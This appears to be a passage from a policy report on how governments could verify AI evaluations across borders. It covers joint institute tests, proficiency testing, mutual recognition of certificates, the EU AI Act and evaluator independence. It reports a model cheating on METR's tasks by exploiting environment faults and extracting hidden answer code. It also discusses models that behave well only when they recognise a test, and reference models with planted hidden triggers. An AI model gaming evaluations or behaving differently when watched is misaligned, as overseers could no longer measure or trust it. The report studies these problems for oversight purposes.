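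The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A second tester with a properly working simulation could therefore have rated the same models as more capable.

The British and American institutes have also worked together outside the network's exercises. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. For Claude they ran separate, complementary tests, which covered more ground than either institute could alone but did little to show whether one could reproduce the other's results. More recently they wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, which NAAIMES recommends to evaluators.

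The network met in Seoul in 2026, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no new joint test. The network's published work from that year is mainly guidance. The best-practice document covers automated tests of what a model can do, but not tests of agents, of safeguards under attack or of how a model tends to behave, which rival governments would probably care about most. Members plan to work on agents next. China is not a member, so the network's earlier joint tests provide little evidence about whether American and Chinese testers would agree.

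### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same tests. Each estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

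To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

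Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10. With b = 1, the curve gives a time horizon of about 7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the horizon is about 37 hours. If the tester discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the horizon is 16 hours.

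METR's real estimates were further apart. Suppose a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, or a regulator issued certificates only to models below that limit. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol would be classified under two versions of the rule.

| How the tester counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Is the estimate below 24 hours? | Is the whole interval below 24 hours? |
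|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | No | No |

If only the estimate matters, the model is permitted when cheating counts as failure and restricted otherwise. If the prover must show that the whole interval is below 24 hours, the model fails in every case. If an accuser must show that the whole interval is above 24 hours, METR's first two intervals would not establish a breach. The wording about uncertainty can therefore matter as much as how cheating is scored.

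Each way of scoring is defensible. METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model has not done the task within the rules. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, so this can underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success makes more sense if the treaty concerns a model's ability to get around restrictions, although the task's length is then a poor measure of how hard the shortcut was. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, though it may seem neutral.

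A treaty could choose one rule in advance, such as METR's usual rule, which would have given 11.3 hours. Two testers using the same rule would still have to catch the same cheats to get the same result. In the illustration above, a tester who missed two of the four cheats would count five successes out of ten and report 16 hours instead of 7. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

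METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The third is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and a 24-hour threshold would be at least as long as its longest task. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. A rival government might accept the trend as evidence but would have less reason to accept OpenAI's scores.

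### How chemists test laboratories

Laboratories in other fields check their methods on reference materials. For example, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can buy a bottle of water with a certified lead content and check whether its own measurement matches. In an *interlaboratory comparison*, several laboratories measure the same or similar items. An organiser can turn this into a *proficiency test* by judging each laboratory's result against criteria set beforehand.

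The organiser needs a correct answer, which can come from a reference laboratory or from the participants' consensus. *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing* (2020) compares laboratories that measured the power of the same engine at different speeds. A laboratory's average reading can be written as a + bx, where x is the true power. A perfect laboratory would have a = 0 and b = 1. One that always reads 2 kilowatts too high has a = 2, and one that reads 3 per cent too high has b = 1.03. Once the organiser knows these errors, a relying party can allow for them.

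Rival states already use proficiency tests in arms control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, sends samples from inspections to laboratories it has designated. A laboratory might receive soil from the site of an alleged attack and have to test it for traces of a nerve agent.

The OPCW holds two proficiency tests a year for environmental samples. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the results. Participants do not know which of a very large number of possible chemicals are present. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States had 15 days to identify suspicious compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The tests also cover how laboratories process samples, record who has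 handled them and report results, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation. A laboratory needs a quality system that meets an international standard and accreditation from a recognised body. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and normally has to take at least one a year. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and in either case it stops receiving real samples.

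In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Four were suspended. The published grades show that four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had at least one C or D in their last three tests. The Romanian laboratory's latest grades were D, C and B. Under the grading rule, it would need As in its next two tests to regain an acceptable record.

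Suspending a laboratory for poor results makes the other laboratories' designations more credible. The same rules apply to every government's laboratories, and the grades are public. But a proficiency test measures competence, and a competent laboratory could still lie about a real sample if its government told it to. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by requiring at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site.

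### What an AI equivalent would need

Instead of chemical samples, the organiser of an AI proficiency test could send out reference models with frozen weights, and publish a hash of each so that every tester could confirm it had the same file. The organiser might train some of the models to have a hidden ability, such as solving one kind of puzzle only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers would receive several models without knowing which had been altered, and would pass if they found the hidden abilities without reporting any in the unaltered models. A model with a harmless hidden ability would be safer to send out than one with a dangerous ability, such as making poisons, but finding the harmless ability would be weaker evidence that a tester could find the dangerous one.

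Testing the graders would be easier. The organiser could send every institute the same recordings of agents at work, some containing known cheats, and compare the labels. In the third joint exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea did something similar on a small scale when they checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks. A larger, blind version could show whether American and Chinese testers would count the same behaviour as cheating.

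AI test questions are harder to share than chemical samples because they lose their value once they leak. A laboratory that learns what was in last year's samples gains little advantage, since the next ones can contain something else. Enclaves can help keep questions from a developer, but a joint scheme also has to share them among testers or ask governments to accept scores on questions they have not read. If ten institutes hold the same questions and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

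Some secrecy is also necessary for safety. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold details such as hazardous biological or cyber datasets. A rival government would then know how a tester worked but could not judge whether the questions measured the intended danger.

Even questions that never leak go out of date. Once the leading models answer nearly all of them correctly, the test can no longer distinguish between those models, and testers have to write harder questions. The new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, but testers could link them by giving both sets to the same unchanged reference model. If it scored 60 per cent on the old questions and 30 per cent on the new ones, they would have a rough idea of how much harder the new set was. As other models improve, the questions have to get harder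 while the reference model stays the same. Once it scores zero on a new set, testers can't tell whether the questions are slightly too hard for it or far beyond it.

Slow qualification is another problem. The OPCW runs two tests a year, so a new laboratory needs about a year to sit the three required for designation. An AI tester might qualify on one generation of models and then have to examine another with different abilities and new ways of cheating. Testing methods are also unsettled, and NIST wrote in 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

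A chemical sample also contains the same compounds whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. An organiser could include reference models trained to do this and see whether testers caught them. Catching them would show that the testers could detect the cues the organiser had planted, but a new model might respond to cues that neither the organiser nor the testers had thought of.

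## When the law of one place accepts certificates from another

A regulator can use a foreign laboratory's result only if its own law allows it, even when that laboratory measures as well as a domestic one. Governments have been writing such permissions for decades, for goods from radios to medicines, and their record is the best guide to what could happen with AI.

### Four things a law can accept

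When an AI system that reads medical scans is developed in one country for sale in another, the second country's regulator might accept the *foreign test data* and nothing more. It would believe the foreign laboratory's report that the system missed 4 of 200 tumours, but decide for itself whether that was good enough.

The regulator could go further and accept a *foreign assessment body*. A certifier abroad would then examine the system against the second country's rules and issue the certificate those rules require. If both countries use the same standard, the regulator could accept a *foreign certificate* of compliance with that standard from a certifier it has never approved. Finally, it could treat *foreign rules as equivalent* and let a system that complies with the first country's law be sold in the second, even though the two laws differ.

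A regulator that accepts test data still decides on each product, while one that accepts equivalence gives up both that decision and its say over the requirements. News that one country "recognises" another's AI audits could refer to any of the four kinds of recognition.

Who signed a mutual recognition arrangement also matters. Both governments and accreditation bodies sign them, and the arrangements may be legally binding or voluntary, according to *Opening Doors Worldwide* from NATA, Australia's accreditor. A voluntary arrangement between accreditors does not oblige any regulator to accept a certificate.

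### From the standard to the regulator

Most certificates depend on a chain of organisations. A standards body writes the requirements, an assessor such as a laboratory or certification company checks a product or organisation against them, and an accreditor checks the assessor. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain that accreditation in the EU covers a specific activity, and each activity has its own standard. Testing laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, product certifiers ISO/IEC 17065, and bodies that audit management systems ISO/IEC 17021-1.

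Until the end of 2025, accreditors checked one another through two international associations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and now fills that role. It is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* reports that it had 126 accreditation bodies as full members that month and that its recognition arrangement covers eleven activities. These include testing, product certification and the running of proficiency tests, but none of the eleven is specific to AI.

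| Link in the chain | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed requirements | Whether they suit the risk |
| Assessor | A finding on one product or organisation | Anything outside the sample, or after the date of the check |
| Accreditor | Confirmation that the assessor is competent and impartial | Whether a particular certificate is right |
| Global ACI arrangement | Evaluation of accreditors by their peers | Whether any regulator will accept the result |
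| Regulator | Permission to use the result in law | Whether the foreign bodies will stay competent |

Governments decide whether to accept accredited results, so the arrangement cannot guarantee what European Accreditation describes as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!" Members of its Asia-Pacific counterpart, for instance, undertake only to promote acceptance, according to APAC (2020). In *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter sent to regulators in April, Global ACI asks them to write a model clause into their rules. The clause would require certificates to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator that has not adopted such a clause can ignore the arrangement.

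An accreditor joins Global ACI's multilateral recognition arrangement for one activity at a time, so the scope of its membership matters. The Czech accreditor's entry in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* (2026) lists ten activities, with dates from 1999 to 2020. Signatories agree to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability", a modest commitment compared with a treaty.

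Accreditors from both the United States and China belonged to the older arrangements. The two countries share no accreditor, but their accreditors have long agreed to treat each other's work as equally reliable in ordinary trade. This shows that rivals can run a common system for checking competence when the stakes are the quality of steel or toys. The agreement is much weaker evidence that either country would accept the other's laboratory findings on whether a model can help build a weapon, because accreditation, like a proficiency test, checks competence and not honesty.

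### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a "high-risk" AI system there. In some cases a *notified body*, an assessor formally appointed by an EU member state, has to carry it out.

Jacobs and colleagues read the Act as requiring a notified body less often than the term "high-risk" suggests. Developers of systems for education, employment and law enforcement, among others, assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems may do the same if they fully apply harmonised standards, but must otherwise use a notified body. An AI system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure in that product's law, and counts as high-risk only if that law requires an outside assessor. Most custom-made medical devices do not need one, so an AI component in such a device may not count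 as high-risk even if a fault in it could kill a patient. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a stake in outside assessment, but readers can check their account of the categories against the Act.

A foreign company selling recruitment software in the EU would therefore not need a foreign certificate. The EU would rely on the company's own declaration, backed by the EU's power to fine the company and order the software off the market. Recognition matters for systems that need an outside assessor, as the medical scanner normally does.

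For those systems, the European Commission's *Article 39* page lists two conditions that must be met before a foreign assessor may be authorised to do a notified body's work. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". The law here accepts a foreign assessment body, the second of the four things a law can accept. The assessor would apply the EU's rules, and a certificate it had issued under its own country's AI law would not count.

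Recital 127, in the Act's introduction, explains the purpose of recognition by linking it to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade (European Commission, *Recital 127*). It says the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty, so no foreign government can use it to demand an agreement.

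No recognition agreement appears to cover the AI Act yet. The EU's established agreements, with countries including the United States, Japan and Australia, list the sectors they cover, and AI is not among them. A foreign laboratory can still contribute, because the Act lets a notified body subcontract some of its work if the developer agrees and the subcontractor meets the same requirements. The notified body remains fully responsible, so the EU has an organisation it can hold to account if the foreign work turns out to be wrong.

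An agreement can also lapse in practice. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's certificates for medical devices for years. When new EU device rules took effect in May 2021, the two sides had not updated that part of their agreement because of a wider dispute about Switzerland's relationship with the EU. Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market, although nobody had found that Swiss assessors had become less competent. This supports the sceptics who regard acceptance as a political choice, since technical competence was necessary for recognition but not enough to maintain it.

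### Standards that are not ready

Assessors in any country need specific criteria to assess against. In the EU, these are meant to come from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that such a standard gains its legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they have evidence that it does not.

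*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the full set of harmonised standards was still incomplete in January 2026, with work due to continue during the year. Developers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Without either, they all need a notified body, which also has no agreed standard to use.

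Some of the delay is due to a real difficulty, which is that a model's answers can vary from run to run. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards should require measured properties to stay within a stated range, rather than require identical outputs. They also argue that general AI standards cannot set meaningful pass marks, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Each sector would need its own pass marks. Two countries could therefore adopt the same general standard, set different pass marks for medical scanners, and still have no reason to accept each other's certificates.

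Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The medical scanner falls under the later date. Negotiators have more time to agree on recognition, but there will be little evidence about which assessors deserve it until they have done some of this work.

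### A certificate for the company, not the system

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI policies, who is responsible for what, how it controls risks and how it improves. In its report on Canada's first accreditation of a certifier for this standard, IAF (2025) contrasts this approach with assessing a single tool.

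Suppose the developer of the medical scanner holds this certificate. An auditor has confirmed that the company has a procedure for testing its systems and that its staff follow it. The procedure might require a manager to approve each system's error rate before release. If the manager approves a scanner that misses one tumour in five, the company has followed its procedure and can keep its certificate, but the scanner may still fail a legal requirement for accuracy. A company could also sell ten systems under one certificate after the auditor looked at the records of only two.

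Autischer and colleagues therefore warn that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. They also examined a system directly, rebuilding software that an interactive film uses to guess people's emotions from their faces and assessing it against a catalogue of technical criteria from Germany's Fraunhofer institute. They found that the training and testing data contained too little information about race and age to show whether the software worked equally well for everyone, and that the software performed inconsistently in tests. The researchers were assessing their own software and covered only two of the catalogue's six areas, so the exercise is better evidence of the value of testing than of the software's quality.

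The same distinction appears in the choice of standard for the assessors. Jacobs and colleagues report that European accreditors prefer that notified bodies under the AI Act meet the standard for product certifiers, because the procedure includes an examination of the system's technical documentation as well as an audit of the company's management.

Relying on an audit alone is risky because a manufacturer can deceive the auditors, as happened with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years and hid it from the auditors of TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The certifier and the manufacturer were in different countries, but both were in the EU and subject to courts that could hear the victims' claims. Patients harmed by a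 system that a certifier outside the EU had approved might have no such court.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still helps a relying party judge whether a company is organised enough to notice its own mistakes. The system for issuing it is also maturing. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers must know about AI, according to UKAS, the British accreditor. Canada's accreditor used evidence from a pilot to approve its first certifier while that standard was still a draft.

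In March 2026 the certifier BSI (2026) announced that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from national bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. A certifier would have little reason to hold three accreditations if one were accepted everywhere. BSI may have wanted to reassure customers who know their own country's accreditor best, but even that suggests that buyers do not treat all accreditations as equal.

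### Mostly self-assessment

Countries can recognise each other's certificates only if each has independent results to offer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such results in the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because they were studying places that have to govern models built elsewhere.

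The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Ninety provided for self-assessment, and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and are counted in both groups, so more than 16 mention neither.

Only six of the 136 were in binding law, and four of those required an evaluation. Two of the four applied to the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though the paper's summary includes only the EU's. The EU provision requires developers of the most capable models to test them but does not require an outside tester.

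Where independent checks exist, governments have usually borrowed them from another field. The scheme for certifying AI in the Dubai International Financial Centre relies on the data protection commissioner's powers to accredit certifiers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial firms to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, much as regulators accredit financial auditors.

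Most provisions that call for a test also do not set a pass mark. Safety testing is the most common type, with 21 provisions, but the great majority do not specify a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. A foreign regulator could learn little from a certificate issued under such a rule except that a test had taken place.

These counts of provisions come from a working paper that the researchers are still revising, and they give more weight to a jurisdiction that writes many guidance documents than to one that writes a single strict law. They also do not measure how often companies hire outside testers, which some do voluntarily. The pattern still suggests that most countries would need to create independent assessment at home before they had much to exchange, because a government that accepted a foreign self-assessment would be trusting the developer.

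### California, Illinois and Brussels

American states have begun to regulate the most capable models without waiting for Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. It does not require an audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators would meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

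House Bill 3506, introduced in the Illinois legislature in February 2025, was stricter. It would require a developer to hire a reputable third-party auditor at least once a year to report on whether the developer had followed its own published safety protocol.

An Illinois-style audit would help a developer in California, because the developer could describe it in its published reports. The audit would not settle whether the developer had met California's requirements, since the auditor would have compared the developer's conduct with the developer's own protocol, not with California law. A developer that had done no more than publish what California requires would have no audit to show in Illinois.

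California's act has a small clause that accepts another authority's rules as equivalent, but it covers only federal rules on reporting safety incidents. A state agency may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with that part of the act. The clause does not extend to Illinois or the EU.

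The EU would be harder to satisfy than either state. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below California's threshold, but the EU presumes that any model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found that the EU's rules have no direct counterpart to "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the terms on which California's duties depend. The EU also asks for evidence about the model itself, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A report finding that a company followed its own protocol could support that evidence but not replace it.

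Article 39 of the EU AI Act covers the work of notified bodies on high-risk systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which the Commission's AI Office enforces, so Article 39 would not apply to an American audit of a leading model even if the EU and the United States signed an agreement. A company could include the audit in the file it gives the AI Office, which would then be accepting foreign test data and drawing its own conclusions.

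### The Common Criteria

Governments have had a working arrangement since the late 1990s for recognising each other's security certificates for computer products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The laboratory relies largely on documents and functional tests at the lowest levels, but at higher levels it needs the source code and tries to break in using increasingly advanced methods.

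In 1998, agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4. About 30 countries now take part, some issuing certificates and others only accepting them. The issuing agencies periodically review one another's work, so each has some direct knowledge of how the others operate.

Before 2014, a manufacturer could largely define its own security claims, and two laboratories working at the same level might do quite different tests. That year the members responded by signing a revised arrangement that generally limited recognition to EAL2, a shallow level of testing. Certificates could count up to EAL4 only if the laboratory used a *collaborative protection profile*, a detailed set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries had written for one type of product.

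A smaller group of European states also recognised each other's certificates at higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. They could do this because a few countries had laboratories with proven skill in attacking such hardware, and each state accepted certificates at those levels only from agencies that had shown they could supervise the laboratories' work.

The arrangement also contains wide exceptions. A member can refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its national law, particularly when it is choosing products to protect classified information. The members declared the arrangement non-binding and agreed not to enforce it in court. Governments have kept it going for more than 25 years without legal enforcement, which suggests that recognition can survive on mutual benefit, although they rely on it least for their most sensitive information.

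China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard and runs its own certification system based on much the same text, but it is not a member of the arrangement. A common standard was therefore not enough to get China and the arrangement's members to recognise each other's certificates, and it may not be enough for AI either. The AI tests that matter most to rivals, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, also resemble tests at the high assurance levels more than those at the low ones, because they depend on skilled attackers, methods that testers prefer to keep secret, and deep access to the product.

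### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it took effect that December. Under most of the agreement, a European laboratory could test goods against American rules before export, and an American laboratory could do the same for European rules. Neither side had to change its requirements. Outcomes differed greatly across the six sectors the agreement covered.

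| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Went into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Went into operation |
| Recreational boats | Went into operation |
| Electrical safety | The EU had suspended it by 2003 |
| Medical devices | Never became fully operational |
| Medicine manufacturing | Stalled for almost two decades, then restarted in 2017 |

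The agreement failed on electrical safety because the two governments, which had signed the same text, disagreed about who had the power to judge whether a laboratory was competent. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration insisted on assessing European laboratories itself before it would accept their certificates. European officials thought the agreement had given this job to European authorities.

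For medicines, the agreement went beyond accepting assessors. Each side was to rely on the other's official factory inspections, carried out under the other's rules, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to find the European inspectorates equivalent to its own. It did not do so during the transition period. Progress came after Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections, and FDA staff began observing European audits of national inspectorates in 2014. The two sides signed a new annex in 2017. The FDA then approved the inspectorates country by country, starting with eight and finishing with the last of the 28 member states in July 2019, more than 21 years after the original signing. It can still inspect a European factory itself if it sees a reason to.

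Countries recognised each other's certificates quickly where a mistake would cause radio interference and slowly where it could injure or kill, even when they were close allies with strong courts and much trade to gain. An AI system that reads scans belongs with the slow sectors. The medicines case shows that recognition can eventually succeed in such sectors if inspectors can watch each other work. But this required each side to open its procedures to the other for years, and an AI model changes much faster than a factory's production line.

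### What recognition gains and what it risks

The main argument for recognition is that it avoids repeating work. ILAC's *Information for Regulators* points out that regulators can evaluate data from accredited laboratories without testing the product again. For AI the saving could be unusually large, because under the AI Act a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment. Suppose a developer sells in 12 markets and makes such a change every three months, and each assessment takes a team two weeks. Without recognition, assessors would spend 96 team-weeks a year on that product. If all 12 markets accepted one assessment of each change, they would spend eight.

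Skilled assessors are scarce, and they could spend the other 88 weeks on products that nobody would otherwise examine. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, judged in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. A country without them must rely on foreign results or have none. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the present mix of rules, companies do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check them.

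Faveri and colleagues expect closer alignment of rules to discourage companies from shopping for the most convenient regulator. That holds if the rules and the quality of the checking both converge. If assessors vary in quality, accepting certificates from many places makes shopping easier. Suppose each assessor has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly passing a certain unsafe system. A developer that must use one particular assessor has a 2 per cent chance of getting a certificate. If it can try up to 20 assessors, its chance rises to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. It can do better still if it knows which assessor is the most lenient.

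Within the EU, the AI Act counters this by requiring developers to declare that they have not applied to another notified body for the same assessment, and by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. A recognition agreement would need the same exchange across borders, including from countries that are reluctant to disclose their companies' failures.

A regulator has less control over foreign assessors than over its own. If it finds one careless, it has to persuade the assessor's own government to act, or refuse the certificates and risk a trade dispute. Agreements usually let a party challenge an assessor's competence, but products may stay on sale during the challenge.

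These risks are a reason to accept less than a full certificate at first. A regulator could start by accepting foreign test data while still making the decision itself. Later, after its own staff had watched selected foreign assessors work, it could let them apply its rules. The World Internet Conference's report similarly recommends exchanging methods and running joint evaluations before gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. The report states that it does not speak for any country, but its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as Western academics. It does at least show that Chinese experts are discussing recognition as a distant aim, in terms that a European regulator would understand.

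Even a successful arrangement of this kind would cover only products that a developer wants to sell. The threat of losing access to a market would not deter a government from training a model in secret.

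## Who does the checking: hired evaluators, foreign inspectors and joint bodies

Markets give a government no leverage over a rival that trains models in secret, so the government needs people who can go and check. Those people might work for the AI company, a charity, one of the governments or a body that several governments run jointly. In each case, somebody can reward or punish them for what they find.

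### Five questions about independence

A relying party can judge a verifier's independence by asking who appoints it, pays it, grants it access, controls what it publishes and can dismiss it. If the prover holds all of these powers, the verifier is a contractor, even if its staff are honest.

An inspector's independence is always relative to a particular party. An inspector employed by the US government is independent of the Chinese government but not of its own employer. American officials can rely on that inspector's account of a Chinese data centre, while Brazil or India has less reason to.

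A verifier that takes no money from the prover can still be weak if the prover decides what it sees. Payment by the prover gets most of the attention because of cases like Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

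METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in was independent in its funding, but OpenAI controlled the investigators' time and access. OpenAI asked two METR employees and an outside researcher to investigate what its agents had done, and METR said it accepted no payment, according to CNBC (2026). The investigators first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had far worse judgment than human researchers.

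### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reported that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It did not specify how the evaluators would be funded, what they could see or whom they would report to, so each company has negotiated its own terms.

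Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

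Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic also chose Faculty as an evaluator. Faculty belongs to the consulting group Accenture, which already did business with Anthropic and promotes its products to companies. According to NPR, the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

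OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will place six people in the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
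- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to debug training runs. This is closer to consulting than to verification.

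The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI noted that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

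| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the verifier? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Transluce, except for computing, equipment and office space |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic, at about the level of its risk assessment teams | OpenAI, request by request |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
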